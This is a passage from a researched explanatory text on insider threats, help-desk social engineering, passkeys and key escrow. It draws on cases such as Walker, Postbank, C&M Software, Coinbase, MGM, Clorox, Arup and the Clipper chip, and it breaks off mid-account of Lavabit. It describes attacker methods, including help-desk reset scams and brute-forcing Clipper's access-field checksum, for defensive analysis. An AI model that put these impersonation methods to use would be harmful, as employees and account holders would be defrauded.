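A copied key works until its owner replaces it, even long after the insider has left. A login that lets someone use a key stops working when the employer cancels it, but by then an attacker may have emptied an account. Customer data helps a fraudster pose convincingly as the customer's bank, though it doesn't unlock anything directly. Customers can't replace their names and addresses as they would a password.

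### John Walker and the US Navy's key lists

John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, began selling secrets while he was a custodian of cryptographic material at Norfolk, Virginia, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024). The Navy enciphered its radio messages on machines, using settings from key lists that it replaced regularly. Walker sold those lists to the Soviet Union.

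American officers already knew that the Soviets had access to some of the machines. North Korea captured the KW-7, the model US forces used most, when it seized the spy ship *Pueblo* in January 1968. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the services assumed their messages would stay secret as long as the Soviets lacked the key lists.

*Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997) dates Walker's sales from at least 1967 until he retired in 1976. By then he had recruited Jerry Whitworth, whose case Diffie used to explain forward secrecy. Whitworth kept supplying the Soviets until he left the Navy in 1984, so they could read naval messages for about 17 years. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB defector, told the FBI that the material had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages.

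Smith, a Navy captain, doubts that most of these messages had much tactical value, because many were probably months old when the Soviets deciphered them. He thinks the worst damage came from what the Soviet Navy learned from them about its own weaknesses and the next generation of American weapons. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, also concluded that the Soviet Union made significant gains in naval warfare because of Walker, according to USNI News (2014).

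Soviet ships kept turning up at the right place and time to watch American exercises, and from the early 1970s a naval intelligence analyst, Rich Haver, suspected something was wrong. Investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable patterns of activity. The National Security Agency (NSA), which was responsible for the Navy's codes, believed no foreign power could break them, and Smith thinks it was probably right. He suggests the agency was also reluctant to believe its own systems and procedures had failed. The German navy had made a similar mistake in the Second World War, when the service that investigated suspected leaks was also responsible for the ciphers.

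The Navy never caught Walker through its own controls. According to FBI Studies (2015), his estranged wife, Barbara, phoned the FBI in November 1984. Agents arrested him the following May. He pleaded guilty to espionage, for which the KGB had paid him about $1 million.

### Postbank's printed master key

Postbank, the banking division of South Africa's Post Office, pays social grants to millions of people. In December 2018, a group of employees printed the bank's 36-digit master key in unencrypted form at an old data centre in Pretoria and stole it. Most of what is known about the theft comes from internal reports leaked to the *Sunday Times* of South Africa. The Paypers' *PostaBank replaces 12 mln bankcards after data breach* (2020) adds that the key had apparently been exposed in July 2018, when the bank moved a data centre.

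FinTech Futures' *Postbank replaces 12m cards after employees steal master key* reports that Postbank employees stole the bank's master key and used it for more than 25,000 fraudulent transactions between March and December 2019. Schneier's *Bank Card "Master Key" Stolen* (2020) says that anyone with the key could read and rewrite account balances and change the data on any of the bank's 12 million cards.

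The bank lost R56 million, about $3.35 million. Cybersecurity Help's *Postbank to replace 12m bank cards after major security breach* dates the start of the losses to March 2018, nine months before the employees printed the key. Either the date is wrong or some of the money was lost in another way.

Toulas reports in *Postbank to Replace 12 Million Bank Cards Following Security Breach* that the bank noticed a problem about three months after the printing, but the fraud continued until the end of 2019. The bank then had to replace every card with one made under a new key. The estimated cost was R1 billion, about 18 times what the thieves had taken.

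### The C&M Software login

Many small Brazilian banks and payment companies connect to Pix, the country's instant-payment system, through technology providers, one of which was C&M Software. The security company Apura described in detail how criminals used C&M to rob its clients, in an account published by LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America.

In March 2025 a stranger approached a junior developer at C&M in a São Paulo bar. The developer told police he sold his login and password for R$5,000 in cash, which a motorcycle courier delivered. In May he received another R$10,000 for entering commands from his own computer, following instructions in a shared online notebook. He dealt with four other people by phone and changed phones every 15 days. The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft* puts his total pay at about $2,700.

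At 2:03 a.m. on Monday 30 June, thieves began moving money out of a central bank account that BMP, one of C&M's clients, used to settle payments with other banks. BMP found out only at 4 a.m., when an employee of another bank phoned about R$18 million that had just arrived there. By 7:04 a.m. the thieves had made 166 transfers totalling R$541 million, or about $100 million, to 29 companies and 79 individuals. Two other institutions told police that they had lost R$104 million and R$49 million, but there is no official total for the losses.

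The institution that sends a Pix payment must sign it digitally. Apura believes the attackers gained access to the clients' private keys, because clients generally shared these with their provider. The central system relied on the institutions to check for fraud and accepted the signed payments, much as DigiNotar's HSM had accepted the intruder's requests.

C&M denies that its software was at fault. It says that the attackers first used the employee's credentials, and possibly others later, and that some clients had not turned on all the available controls. BTW Media points out that no public investigation has traced every step from the developer's login to the signed payments. Police said they had blocked R$270 million of the stolen money.

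### Coinbase's support agents

Criminals paid support agents for Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, to copy customers' names, addresses, account data and images of identity documents. The criminals planned to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The agents worked outside the United States, and the newsletter writer Molly White notes that they reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year.

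Coinbase (2025) disclosed in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had received an email on 11 May demanding money to keep the data private. The company refused to pay the $20 million demanded. It estimated that repairing the damage and reimbursing customers would cost $180 million to $400 million (Fortune, 2025).

Coinbase notified the Maine Attorney General that 69,461 people were affected and described the cause as "insider wrongdoing". The estimated cost is therefore between $2,600 and $5,800 per person, the higher figure being more than an agent reportedly earned in a year.

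The notice dates the breach to 26 December 2024 and its discovery to 11 May 2025, the day of the email. But White points out that, by Coinbase's own account, the company had been dealing with the problem for months. In February an independent investigator known as ZachXBT had warned that Coinbase users were losing tens of millions of dollars a month to scams, though it is unclear how many of these used data from the bribed agents. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former agent in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

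### What insiders were paid

The C&M figures come from the developer's statement and a police inquiry, the Coinbase figures from the company's official filings, and the Postbank figures from leaked internal reports. The payment to Walker is an estimate, and the number of messages in his case comes from Yurchenko.

| Case | Paid to insiders | What the buyer or thief gained | Time until noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
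| Walker | About $1 million | Keys to more than a million messages | About 17 years |
| Postbank | No known buyer | Up to R56 million | About 3 months after the printing |
| C&M Software | R$15,000 | R$541 million from BMP, before recoveries | More than 3 months after the login was sold, 2 hours after the first transfer |
| Coinbase | Not public | Data on 69,461 people | Up to 4½ months |

What an insider is paid seems to depend more on what the person will accept than on what the access is worth. Walker's $1 million works out at less than $60,000 a year. The C&M attackers took about R$36,000 from BMP for every real they paid the developer. But they needed more than the bribe to carry out the theft. The group had at least five members, spent about four months or more on the plan, and needed an understanding of Brazil's payment systems and accounts to receive the money. One company that received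 R$45 million had opened 19 days before the theft.

These cases are a biased sample because they include only insiders who were discovered. Postbank and BMP noticed missing money, and Coinbase received a ransom demand. Walker's buyer had good reason to keep quiet, and Walker might never have been caught if his wife had not called the FBI. A spy who copies a key for a careful government may leave no such evidence. Microsoft's unproven explanations for how the key used by Storm-0558 was stolen include theft by an insider.

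The cases also don't show how often people refuse a bribe, since someone who refuses and tells nobody leaves no record. We therefore can't use them to estimate p, the chance that a custodian yields, in the quorum formula. Breach notices like the one in Maine are also a poor guide to how common insider theft is, because they cover breaches of personal data and wouldn't include a theft of naval keys or of a bank's own money.

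### How the defences would have fared

**Vetting.** Walker held a Top Secret Crypto clearance, according to *The Walker Spy Ring*, a chapter in a history of American counterintelligence. Smith argues that proper background investigations should have ensured that people with such access were trustworthy, but that the Navy did not follow the established procedures. Even a thorough check describes a person only as they were when it was done. C&M's developer joined in 2022, about three years before anyone offered him money. Vetting at hiring is better suited to catching people who arrive with bad intentions, such as workers placed by a hostile organisation. Better pay might make support agents harder to bribe, but criminals who hope for $20 million can also raise their offer.

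Dual control, a rule that two people must be present whenever anyone handles a key, would have made it harder for Walker to copy the lists alone. It is weaker against collusion, because two people who have the same employer and face the same temptation are not independent custodians. At Postbank, several employees took part in the theft.

Brazil's response to the C&M theft divides control between two organisations. In September 2025 the central bank limited transfers to R$15,000 each for institutions that connect through a provider. Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2025) sets two conditions for lifting the limit: the provider must obtain new accreditation, and an independent auditor must confirm that the institution keeps its signing keys from the provider and checks each transaction for tampering before signing it. Under the limit, the thieves would have needed about 36,000 transfers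 to take R$541 million from BMP, or two every second for five hours.

If BMP alone had held its keys, an intruder at C&M could have prepared false payments but not signed them. BMP would still have needed to compare each payment with its own record of what customers had ordered. If it had relied on C&M's systems for that record, it could have been misled as Bybit's signers were.

**Least privilege** means giving each person only the access their job requires. It might have kept a junior developer's login away from live payments, although the attackers may have used other credentials too. Coinbase could have let agents open a customer's record only while that customer had an open request, which would have slowed bulk copying. But agents need to see some customer data, just as Walker needed to handle key lists. The Navy could have removed that need only with equipment that loaded keys without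 showing them to anyone. HSMs now do this for many keys, but Postbank's employees still managed to print theirs.

**Rotation.** Replacing keys regularly limits what a thief can do with one stolen copy, but it doesn't stop an insider who can copy the replacements too. The Navy kept issuing new key lists, and Walker and Whitworth kept selling them. Smith points out that even a new cipher system would not have helped, because the two men would have passed on its details immediately. At Postbank the thieves had a single copy, so a new master key would have shut them out, but it required 12 million new cards, and the bank faced a bill of R1 billion. A bank that can change its master key cheaply can do so on suspicion of a theft.

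**Monitoring.** Logs of who used a key or opened a record can expose an insider, but often only after the damage is done. Coinbase could not recover copied data by dismissing a dishonest agent. In Brazil, the owner of two cryptocurrency platforms said the platforms had detected unusual purchases at 12:18 a.m., almost two hours before money began to leave BMP's account, and had tightened their checks. BMP heard nothing until the phone call at 4 a.m.

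The central bank's new rules require providers to check for unusual amounts and volumes before they submit a payment. A paying institution may also hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes during the working day and for an hour at other times. A one-hour hold would have let BMP cancel the transfers made in the hour before the phone call, if the attackers could not disable it through C&M. The earliest transfers would already have gone through unless someone had been monitoring them at three in the morning.

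## Deceiving administrators and help desks

An employee who resets a password for an impostor usually believes they are helping a colleague, unlike the developer at C&M, who knew he was selling his login. Bribery controls such as vetting and better pay therefore do little to prevent these resets.

### Why attackers target account recovery

Companies protect important accounts with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone or a touch on a hardware token, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. But employees lose phones and break tokens, so every company needs someone who can reset a password or enrol a new device. An impostor who persuades that person to do either can log in, however strong the original factors were.

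Restoring a caller's access is hard to do safely because the caller has lost, or claims to have lost, the usual means of proving who they are. The help desk often has to rely instead on facts that other people can find out, such as an employee number or a manager's name. Caution also conflicts with the help desk's job of getting people back to work, because a cautious agent will delay many honest callers for each impostor they stop.

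### From a phone call to a key

*Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory by the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA that they updated with foreign partners in July 2025, describes how one criminal group deceives help desks. The group's members look for employees with broad access and collect personal details about them from social media and leaked databases. They first call to learn what the help desk asks for before a reset, and call again to gather the answers for one employee. They then request the reset and register their own device as the second factor.

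Once inside, the group searches for documents about where the company stores its passwords, and copies source code and code-signing certificates. A thief who gets the private key for such a certificate can publish malware under the company's name. An administrator's account may also let the intruder use keys held in an HSM. Members often read the security team's messages and join its conference calls to learn what the team knows.

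Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, described a more powerful version in *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023). Callers persuaded service desks at several of its US customers to reset every MFA factor on the accounts of top administrators. The attackers used those accounts to connect a second login system, which they controlled, to the customer's. The customer's applications accepted the user identities that system supplied, so the attackers could log in as almost anyone. Storm-0558 had gained similar power over mailboxes by stealing Microsoft's signing key.

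### MGM Resorts

Okta published its warning on 1 September 2023, and on 9 September it added advice not to let help-desk staff manage the accounts of top administrators. Two days later an intruder copied customer data from MGM Resorts, an Okta customer that runs more than 30 casino hotels.

Computer Weekly reports that callers deceived service-desk staff at MGM and its rival Caesars into resetting all the authentication factors on Okta administrator accounts. Its account of what the attackers did next relies partly on their own claims. MGM disclosed a social-engineering attack, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and had its systems fully working again by the end of the month. During the disruption, slot machines and hotel key cards stopped working. Palmeri (2023) reported from MGM's filing that the company expected the attack to reduce its profit by $100 million and had also spent less than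 $10 million on consultants and lawyers.

The disruption was obvious to anyone in the hotels, but the data theft took longer to establish. MGM Resorts' *Notice of Data Breach* (2023) says the company determined around 29 September, 18 days after the theft, that the intruder had taken names, dates of birth and driver's licence numbers, along with some customers' passport or Social Security numbers. Details like these can help an impostor get past another company's help desk.

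### Clorox's lawsuit against Cognizant

The American cleaning-products maker Clorox paid the contractor Cognizant to run its help desk. Clorox is now suing Cognizant over an attack on 11 August 2023, and the complaint quotes recordings of the calls. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which the caller says they cannot connect without a password and the agent answers, "Oh, OK. OK. So let me provide the password to you OK?"

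The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* reports the allegation that a help-desk agent reset a caller's passwords and MFA without checking who was calling. More calls that day allegedly led to more resets, and the agent also changed the phone number that received the impersonated employee's login codes. According to the lawsuit, the intruder used this first account to study the company, then obtained resets for a second employee, who worked in IT security and had much wider access.

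Clorox says it found the intrusion after three hours but still had to take nearly all its systems offline and process orders by hand. It claims $380 million in damages, including $49 million for repairs, and has received $100 million from insurers. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inept. Atkins (2026), in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, reports that a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the suit continue. The court has not yet decided whether Clorox's account is right.

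Clorox's procedure required agents to send callers to a verification tool or, if it was unavailable, to ask for their username and their manager's name. Agents also had to email the employee and the manager after each reset. According to the complaint, the agent did none of this. The fallback questions would have been weak even if the agent had asked them, because a caller who had done the research that the FBI and CISA describe could have answered both. The emails might have worked better, since the real employee would have known they had not asked for a reset.

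### Marks and Spencer

The British retailer Marks and Spencer was breached despite spending heavily on security. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told members of parliament that an attacker got in on 17 April 2025 through "sophisticated impersonation", partly by way of another company (House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He insisted, "They didn't just rock up and say 'Would you change my password?'" A commentary from King's College London says a contractor's support desk seems to have reset an administrator's password. Norman's evidence neither confirms this nor rules it out.

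M&S noticed the intrusion on 19 April, two days after it began, and told the public on 22 April. The attackers first contacted the company directly about a week after they got in. M&S shut down many of its systems to contain the damage, which stopped online sales and cost about £10 million in profit a week. Norman estimated the total loss of profit at £300 million, before insurance. By then M&S had trebled its cybersecurity staff to 80 people over two or three years and doubled its cybersecurity spending.

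Norman pointed out that 50,000 people worked on the company's systems and that an attacker needed to be lucky with only one of them, whereas a quorum would require an attacker to compromise several people. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of yielding, an attacker who could try them all would succeed more than 99% of the time. Few attackers could make 50,000 attempts without anyone reporting them, and most of those people could not give an intruder much access. But a company of this size can't rely on every employee and contractor to make the right decision.

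### How common these attacks are, and how soon victims notice

In September 2025 the US Justice Department attributed extortion attacks on 47 American organisations since May 2022 to Scattered Spider, and put the ransoms paid at $115 million or more, according to CyberScoop. The group's alleged targets include the federal courts. A US complaint described by Fortune (2025) accuses a man named Jubair of tricking the courts' help desk into resetting a password in January 2025, then taking over a magistrate judge's account and searching the mailbox for "subpoena" and "scattered spider".

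Voice phishing, or deception by phone, accounted for 11% of the incidents that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, according to CyberScoop. Software flaws accounted for 32% and were the most common way in for the sixth year running. These figures cover only one company's cases and do not show how much effort each method took or how often it failed.

Clorox and M&S found their intruders within hours or days, much sooner than most victims. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median time to detection of 14 days across all its investigations. Extortionists have to reveal themselves to get paid, and in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases the attackers told the victim about the intrusion. The median for espionage cases was 122 days.

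### A false recruiter and the theft from DMM Bitcoin

An attacker can also bypass the help desk and approach an employee directly. In March 2024 a North Korean hacker posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn contacted an employee who had access to the wallet system at Ginco, a Japanese company that made wallet software. SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* reports that the hacker sent the employee a malicious program disguised as a test for job applicants. According to the FBI, from mid-May the attackers used stolen session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, to pose as the employee on Ginco's internal communications system.

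One of Ginco's customers was the exchange DMM Bitcoin. In late May a DMM employee made a genuine request to transfer bitcoin, and the attackers probably altered the request as it passed through Ginco. DMM lost 4,502.9 bitcoin, then worth $308 million. Japan's National Police Agency, in its *Alert*, puts the loss at about 48.2 billion yen and attributes the theft to the North Korean group TraderTraitor. DMM noticed the missing bitcoin the same day, but the attackers had first compromised Ginco about two months earlier.

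The attackers deceived someone at a supplier and then changed a transaction that the exchange's staff had begun in good faith, as happened at Bybit nine months later. DMM's employee could have followed every company procedure and still sent the money to the thieves. The Record's *FBI attributes largest crypto hack of 2024 to North Korea’s TraderTraitor* adds that the exchange borrowed 55 billion yen to cover the loss and later announced that it would close. Japan's financial regulator found serious problems in DMM's risk management and complained that the company's first report did not explain the cause.

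People who keep their own cryptocurrency have no supplier or help desk between them and a fraudulent caller. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2024 a group of young men deceived a stranger into giving up bitcoin worth more than $240 million. The FBI arrested an alleged ringleader a month later.

### Cloned voices and faces

The best-known theft by synthetic video happened at Arup, a British engineering company, in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, and suspected fraud. The employee then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the officer and other colleagues, set the doubts aside, and made fifteen transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). About a week after the first message, the employee checked with head office and discovered the fraud.

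Arup confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images. Hong Kong police believed the criminals had made the video beforehand from public recordings and added synthetic voices, so the figures on the screen probably interacted little with the employee. The criminals obtained money and did not break into Arup's systems, but the case shows that a synthetic face can overcome an employee's existing suspicion.

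A cloned voice fails if the listener asks for something the impostor does not know. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that a Ferrari executive had taken a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

It is much less clear whether AI played any part in the help-desk attacks. Published accounts of the attacks on MGM, Clorox and M&S describe impersonation but do not establish that anyone cloned a voice. Help-desk agents at large companies have usually never spoken to the employee being impersonated, so the attacker's own voice may be enough.

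The same is true of the best-documented phone campaigns of 2026. ITPro's *Google issues warning over ShinyHunters-branded vishing campaigns* reports that in January callers posing as IT staff told employees that their company was updating its MFA settings. The callers collected passwords and login codes through fake websites and enrolled their own devices. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) attributes the campaigns' success to social engineering, not to a flaw in any supplier's product. The method needs a plausible caller and a convincing website, and criminals had both before voice cloning became cheap.

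### What passkeys stop

A passkey is a private key that replaces or supplements a password and is stored on a phone, computer or hardware token. When an employee registers with a website, the device creates a key pair for that site's address and sends the site the public key. At each login the site sends a random number, and the device signs it together with the address the browser reports.

If a caller sends an employee of bank.example to a false page at bank-helpdesk.example, the employee's device has no passkey for that address and will not use the one for bank.example there. Even an employee who believes the caller has no code to read out. A code from a phone lacks this protection, because the employee can type it into any page and the attacker can pass it on within seconds.

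In July 2022, attackers sent at least 76 Cloudflare employees text messages linking to a fake login page. According to Cloudflare, three employees entered their passwords, but the attackers could not log in because every account also required a hardware token bound to the real site's address.

Passkeys protect the login but not what happens before or after it. Malware can steal a session after a genuine login, as it did from Safe's developer, or an employee can install remote-control software at a caller's request. Many companies also keep text-message codes as a fallback, which attackers can choose instead of the passkey. Most importantly, if a help desk can enrol new passkeys, an attacker can trick it into enrolling one of their own.

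### Checking a request to reset an account

Mandiant advises help desks never to reset a password during an incoming call. The agent should hang up and call the employee back on a number the company already has. This stops a caller who is only pretending to be the employee, but not one who has persuaded the phone company to transfer the employee's number to another SIM card, a technique that the FBI and CISA attribute to Scattered Spider. Calling back would also fail if an attacker had already persuaded the company to change the number on file, as allegedly happened at Clorox. Help desks therefore need to check requests to change a phone number as carefully as requests to reset a password.

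Mandiant also tells agents to reject callers who offer only an employee number, a Social Security number or a manager's name, because the attackers already have such data from earlier breaches. During periods of high risk, it recommends a live video call in which the employee holds an identity document beside their face. This is stricter than any check described in Clorox's complaint. But the Arup fraud shows that a video call does not prove identity, and criminals can buy images of identity documents, as they did from Coinbase's support agents. Meeting in person is safer when the employee can get to an office.

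Requiring a second approver means the attacker has to deceive two people. If a help desk agent and a manager each have a 5% chance of being fooled, and they decide independently, an impostor succeeds once in 400 attempts instead of once in 20. Most of this benefit disappears if the manager approves whatever the help desk forwards, so the manager should speak to the employee separately, or at least know that the employee really has lost a phone.

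Waiting periods give the real employee time to object. A company could delay a new device on an administrator's account for 24 hours and immediately alert the old device and the manager. At Clorox, where staff found the intruder in three hours, such a delay might have prevented the damage. M&S took two days to notice, so a delay without an alert might only have postponed the attack. An honest administrator also loses a day's work while waiting, possibly during an outage. Registering a spare hardware token in advance avoids most of these delays, because an employee who loses one token can log in with the other.

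### Why fixed rules work better than training

Organisations usually respond to a successful deception by training staff to recognise the next one. Two large experiments suggest this achieves little. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a hospital system in San Diego. Employees who received training after falling for a message failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who received none. The content of the message mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update a password, compared with about 31% for a supposed change to the holiday policy.

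Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training of this kind did not make them more resistant to phishing and may even have made some more careless. Employees who reported suspicious emails with a button did let the company detect new campaigns quickly. Both experiments tested email, so training might work better for help-desk agents who rehearse phone calls.

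An attacker who can keep calling has good odds even against agents who have been trained effectively. If an impostor calls 20 agents and each has a 5% chance of giving in, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If training cuts each agent's chance to 4%, the overall chance falls only to 56%.

If the software blocks a reset until the employee has answered a call-back and a manager has approved it, an agent who believes the caller's story still can't carry it out. The software has to enforce this rule because agents can ignore a written procedure, as one allegedly did at Clorox. For top administrators, Okta goes further and advises giving help-desk staff no power over those accounts. An impostor then has to deceive one of the few people who do have that power, and the company can require two of them to act together.

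The attacker can still try to defeat the checks by hijacking the employee's phone number or deceiving the manager. Executives who lose their phones while travelling will also press for exceptions to the rule, and if the help desk can grant them, attackers will pose as executives who have lost their phones.

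## Key escrow and legal orders to hand over keys

Key escrow sets keys aside so that people who never had access, such as police or an employer, can read the data later. A court can also order custodians to hand over keys that were never escrowed. In both cases the custodian knowingly gives access to the data, so even strong encryption does not protect it.

### How to build in access

Suppose Alice sends Bob an encrypted message. Her phone makes a random session key, encrypts the message with it, and encrypts the session key with Bob's public key. In an escrow system, the phone also encrypts the session key with an escrow agent's public key. The agent's private key can then decrypt every message sent through the system, including old messages that were recorded. Alice and Bob lose forward secrecy, because they can delete their own keys but not the agent's.

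A provider can store recovery keys for its customers. BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption for Windows, has a recovery key that unlocks the disk when the usual login fails. If a customer has stored that key with Microsoft, the customer can retrieve it after forgetting a password, and police with a warrant can also get it from Microsoft.

Encrypted messaging apps allow a less visible method. In an end-to-end encrypted chat, only the participants' devices hold the keys that decrypt messages, but the provider's server sends each phone the list of public keys for the group. The provider could add a police key to that list and suppress the notice that someone has joined. Every phone in the group would then encrypt its messages to the police as well, without anyone having to weaken the cipher or surrender a key. Two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested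 this method in a 2018 essay.

Users can detect an added key by comparing their keys in person. Some services also publish their users' public keys in logs similar to Certificate Transparency, so a phone can detect a key its owner never added. But the provider writes the app that makes these checks, and could change it.

The FBI has shown that adding a hidden recipient to encrypted messages works. From 2018 to 2021 it secretly helped run ANOM, a messaging service that criminals bought on modified phones. The app sent investigators a decryptable copy of each message. Police around the world arrested more than 800 people when the operation ended.

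### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, a tamper-resistant chip for encrypting phone calls. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, a retrospective by the cryptographer Matt Blaze, describes it. The chip used Skipjack, a National Security Agency cipher with an 80-bit key. Before two chips could communicate, they had to exchange a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), which contained an encrypted copy of the session key.

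Each Clipper chip had its own permanent unit key, which the government split between two escrow agents, NIST and the Treasury Department, using the XOR operation. If the unit key were 1011, for example, one agent might get a random number, 0110, and the other would get 1101, the XOR of the key and that number. XORing the two parts gives 1011 again, but to someone with only one part, all 16 possible four-bit keys remain equally likely.

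The LEAF was 128 bits long and had three parts:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the session key, encrypted with the unit key (80 bits)
- a checksum, which depended partly on the session key (16 bits)

The chip then encrypted the whole LEAF with a family key that all Clipper chips shared. To listen to a call, police recorded it, decrypted the LEAF with the family key and read the serial number. They sent this number to both agents with proof of legal authority. Each agent released its part of the unit key, and the police combined the parts to decrypt the session key, which they used to decrypt the call.

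Because the unit key was split between escrow agents, one dishonest agent could not decrypt anything alone. But once police had combined the parts, they could decrypt every call the chip had ever encrypted or would encrypt. Only rules and the design of the police equipment limited them to the calls a court had authorised.

### How Blaze defeated the access field

A receiving chip decrypted a call only if it got a valid Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). It did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the encrypted session key in the LEAF was the right one and relied on the checksum instead. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that a user could exploit this to keep the encryption and disable the police access.

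A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. The sender could feed random strings to their own chip until it accepted one, then send that string instead of the genuine LEAF. On the prototype card that Blaze tested, the search took less than an hour on average. The receiver's chip would decrypt the message normally, but police who opened the false LEAF would find a random serial number and a useless key.

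An hour's wait made the method impractical for most phone calls, but not for email or stored files. NIST (1994) replied that key escrow had met its basic design objective of giving users very secure communications while preserving lawful wiretaps. It also stressed that private-sector use was voluntary.

A longer checksum would have fixed this flaw. With 64 bits, the search would have taken about 280 trillion times as long. But two people could have encrypted their message with other software before giving it to the chip, which no checksum could prevent. Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, found attacks on Clipper and several rival escrow designs. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

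### The case for lawful access

Supporters argue from the powers that courts already have. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a British government spokesperson who says that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and adds, "The online world is no different." On this view, a company that sells encryption nobody can open has put terrorists and child abusers beyond the reach of a valid warrant. The spokesperson also says that elected governments and judges, not the boardrooms of technology companies, should make decisions about public safety.

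Encryption does keep evidence from investigators. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026) cites a 2025 court document in which a forensic expert at the US immigration agency ICE said the agency had no tools for breaking into devices encrypted with BitLocker. ANOM showed how much police can learn from reading criminals' messages.

It is harder to say how many cases fail for this reason. The FBI told Congress that it had been unable to open about 7,800 phones in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. Press reports put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000. Even the correct figure would not show how many of those phones held evidence that investigators could not find elsewhere.

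### The case in *Keys Under Doormats*

Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Diffie, Blaze and Anderson, responded to a new round of proposals for access to encrypted data in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). The paper argues that requiring access would reverse good practice. Engineers try to delete keys as soon as they are no longer needed, but an access system has to keep the keys or a way to recover them.

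The paper also objects that whoever holds the access keys becomes a target, because one theft could expose millions of people. It adds that access makes software more complex, because software makers would have to build, test and update a feature that police forces in many countries could use. The flaw in Clipper's checksum is a small example of how such a feature can go wrong. The authors refuse to treat access as a serious proposal until its supporters describe a concrete design that experts can examine.

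Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed a key escrow scheme for phones in 2018. Each phone would encrypt its passcode with the manufacturer's public key. Police who had the phone and a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it with a private key kept in a hardware security module (HSM). Ozzie pointed out that manufacturers already guard keys of comparable value, which they use to sign software updates.

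That is a reasonable answer to the claim that nobody can guard such a key. But a company signs a limited number of updates, each prepared by its own engineers. It would have to use an access key whenever any of thousands of police forces sent a request. It could not hold a ceremony like IANA's for every phone, and if an HSM decrypted passcodes all day, the company would have to rely on staff to recognise false requests.

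### Intrusions into wiretap systems

A 1994 US law requires phone companies to build their networks so they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In late 2024 the public learned that hackers known as Salt Typhoon had been inside those networks. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that they breached at least nine major providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of leading politicians, among them Donald Trump. *APT Profile* (Orion Policy Institute, 2026) links the group to China's Ministry of State Security.

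The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2024 that the hackers had reached systems the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. The following month, the FBI and CISA confirmed that the intruders had copied information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. A list of wiretap targets may be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than the recordings, because it could reveal which of its spies the FBI is watching.

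This only partly supports the warning about concentrated targets. Ordinary phone calls are not end-to-end encrypted, so intruders who control a carrier's network can collect calls and call records without touching the wiretap system. No public evidence shows that the hackers got in through that system, and they did not need an escrowed key.

A case in Greece is closer to the risk described in the 2015 paper. In 2004 and 2005 intruders listened to about 100 phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. They secretly switched on interception functions that the manufacturer, Ericsson, had built into the exchanges for lawful wiretaps. Vodafone had not bought the software that would have managed those functions and recorded their use, so its staff had no ordinary way to see the taps.

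Governments have also been slow to secure the systems they require. Gallagher reports that a June 2022 study commissioned by CISA identified "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks, and that the agency kept the study from the public for four years. In January 2025 the US communications regulator, the FCC, ruled that the 1994 law obliged carriers to secure their networks, but it later withdrew the ruling. *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bill that would create best practices and independent certification, but only for companies that choose to take part. In December 2024, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications.

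### Lavabit's site key

Lavabit, a small email company in Texas, had about 400,000 users and encrypted many of their stored messages with keys that depended on their passwords. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to record who was in contact with one user, later identified as Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents about US surveillance. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, did not provide the data, and in July the FBI obtained a warrant for the private key that secured connections to the site.

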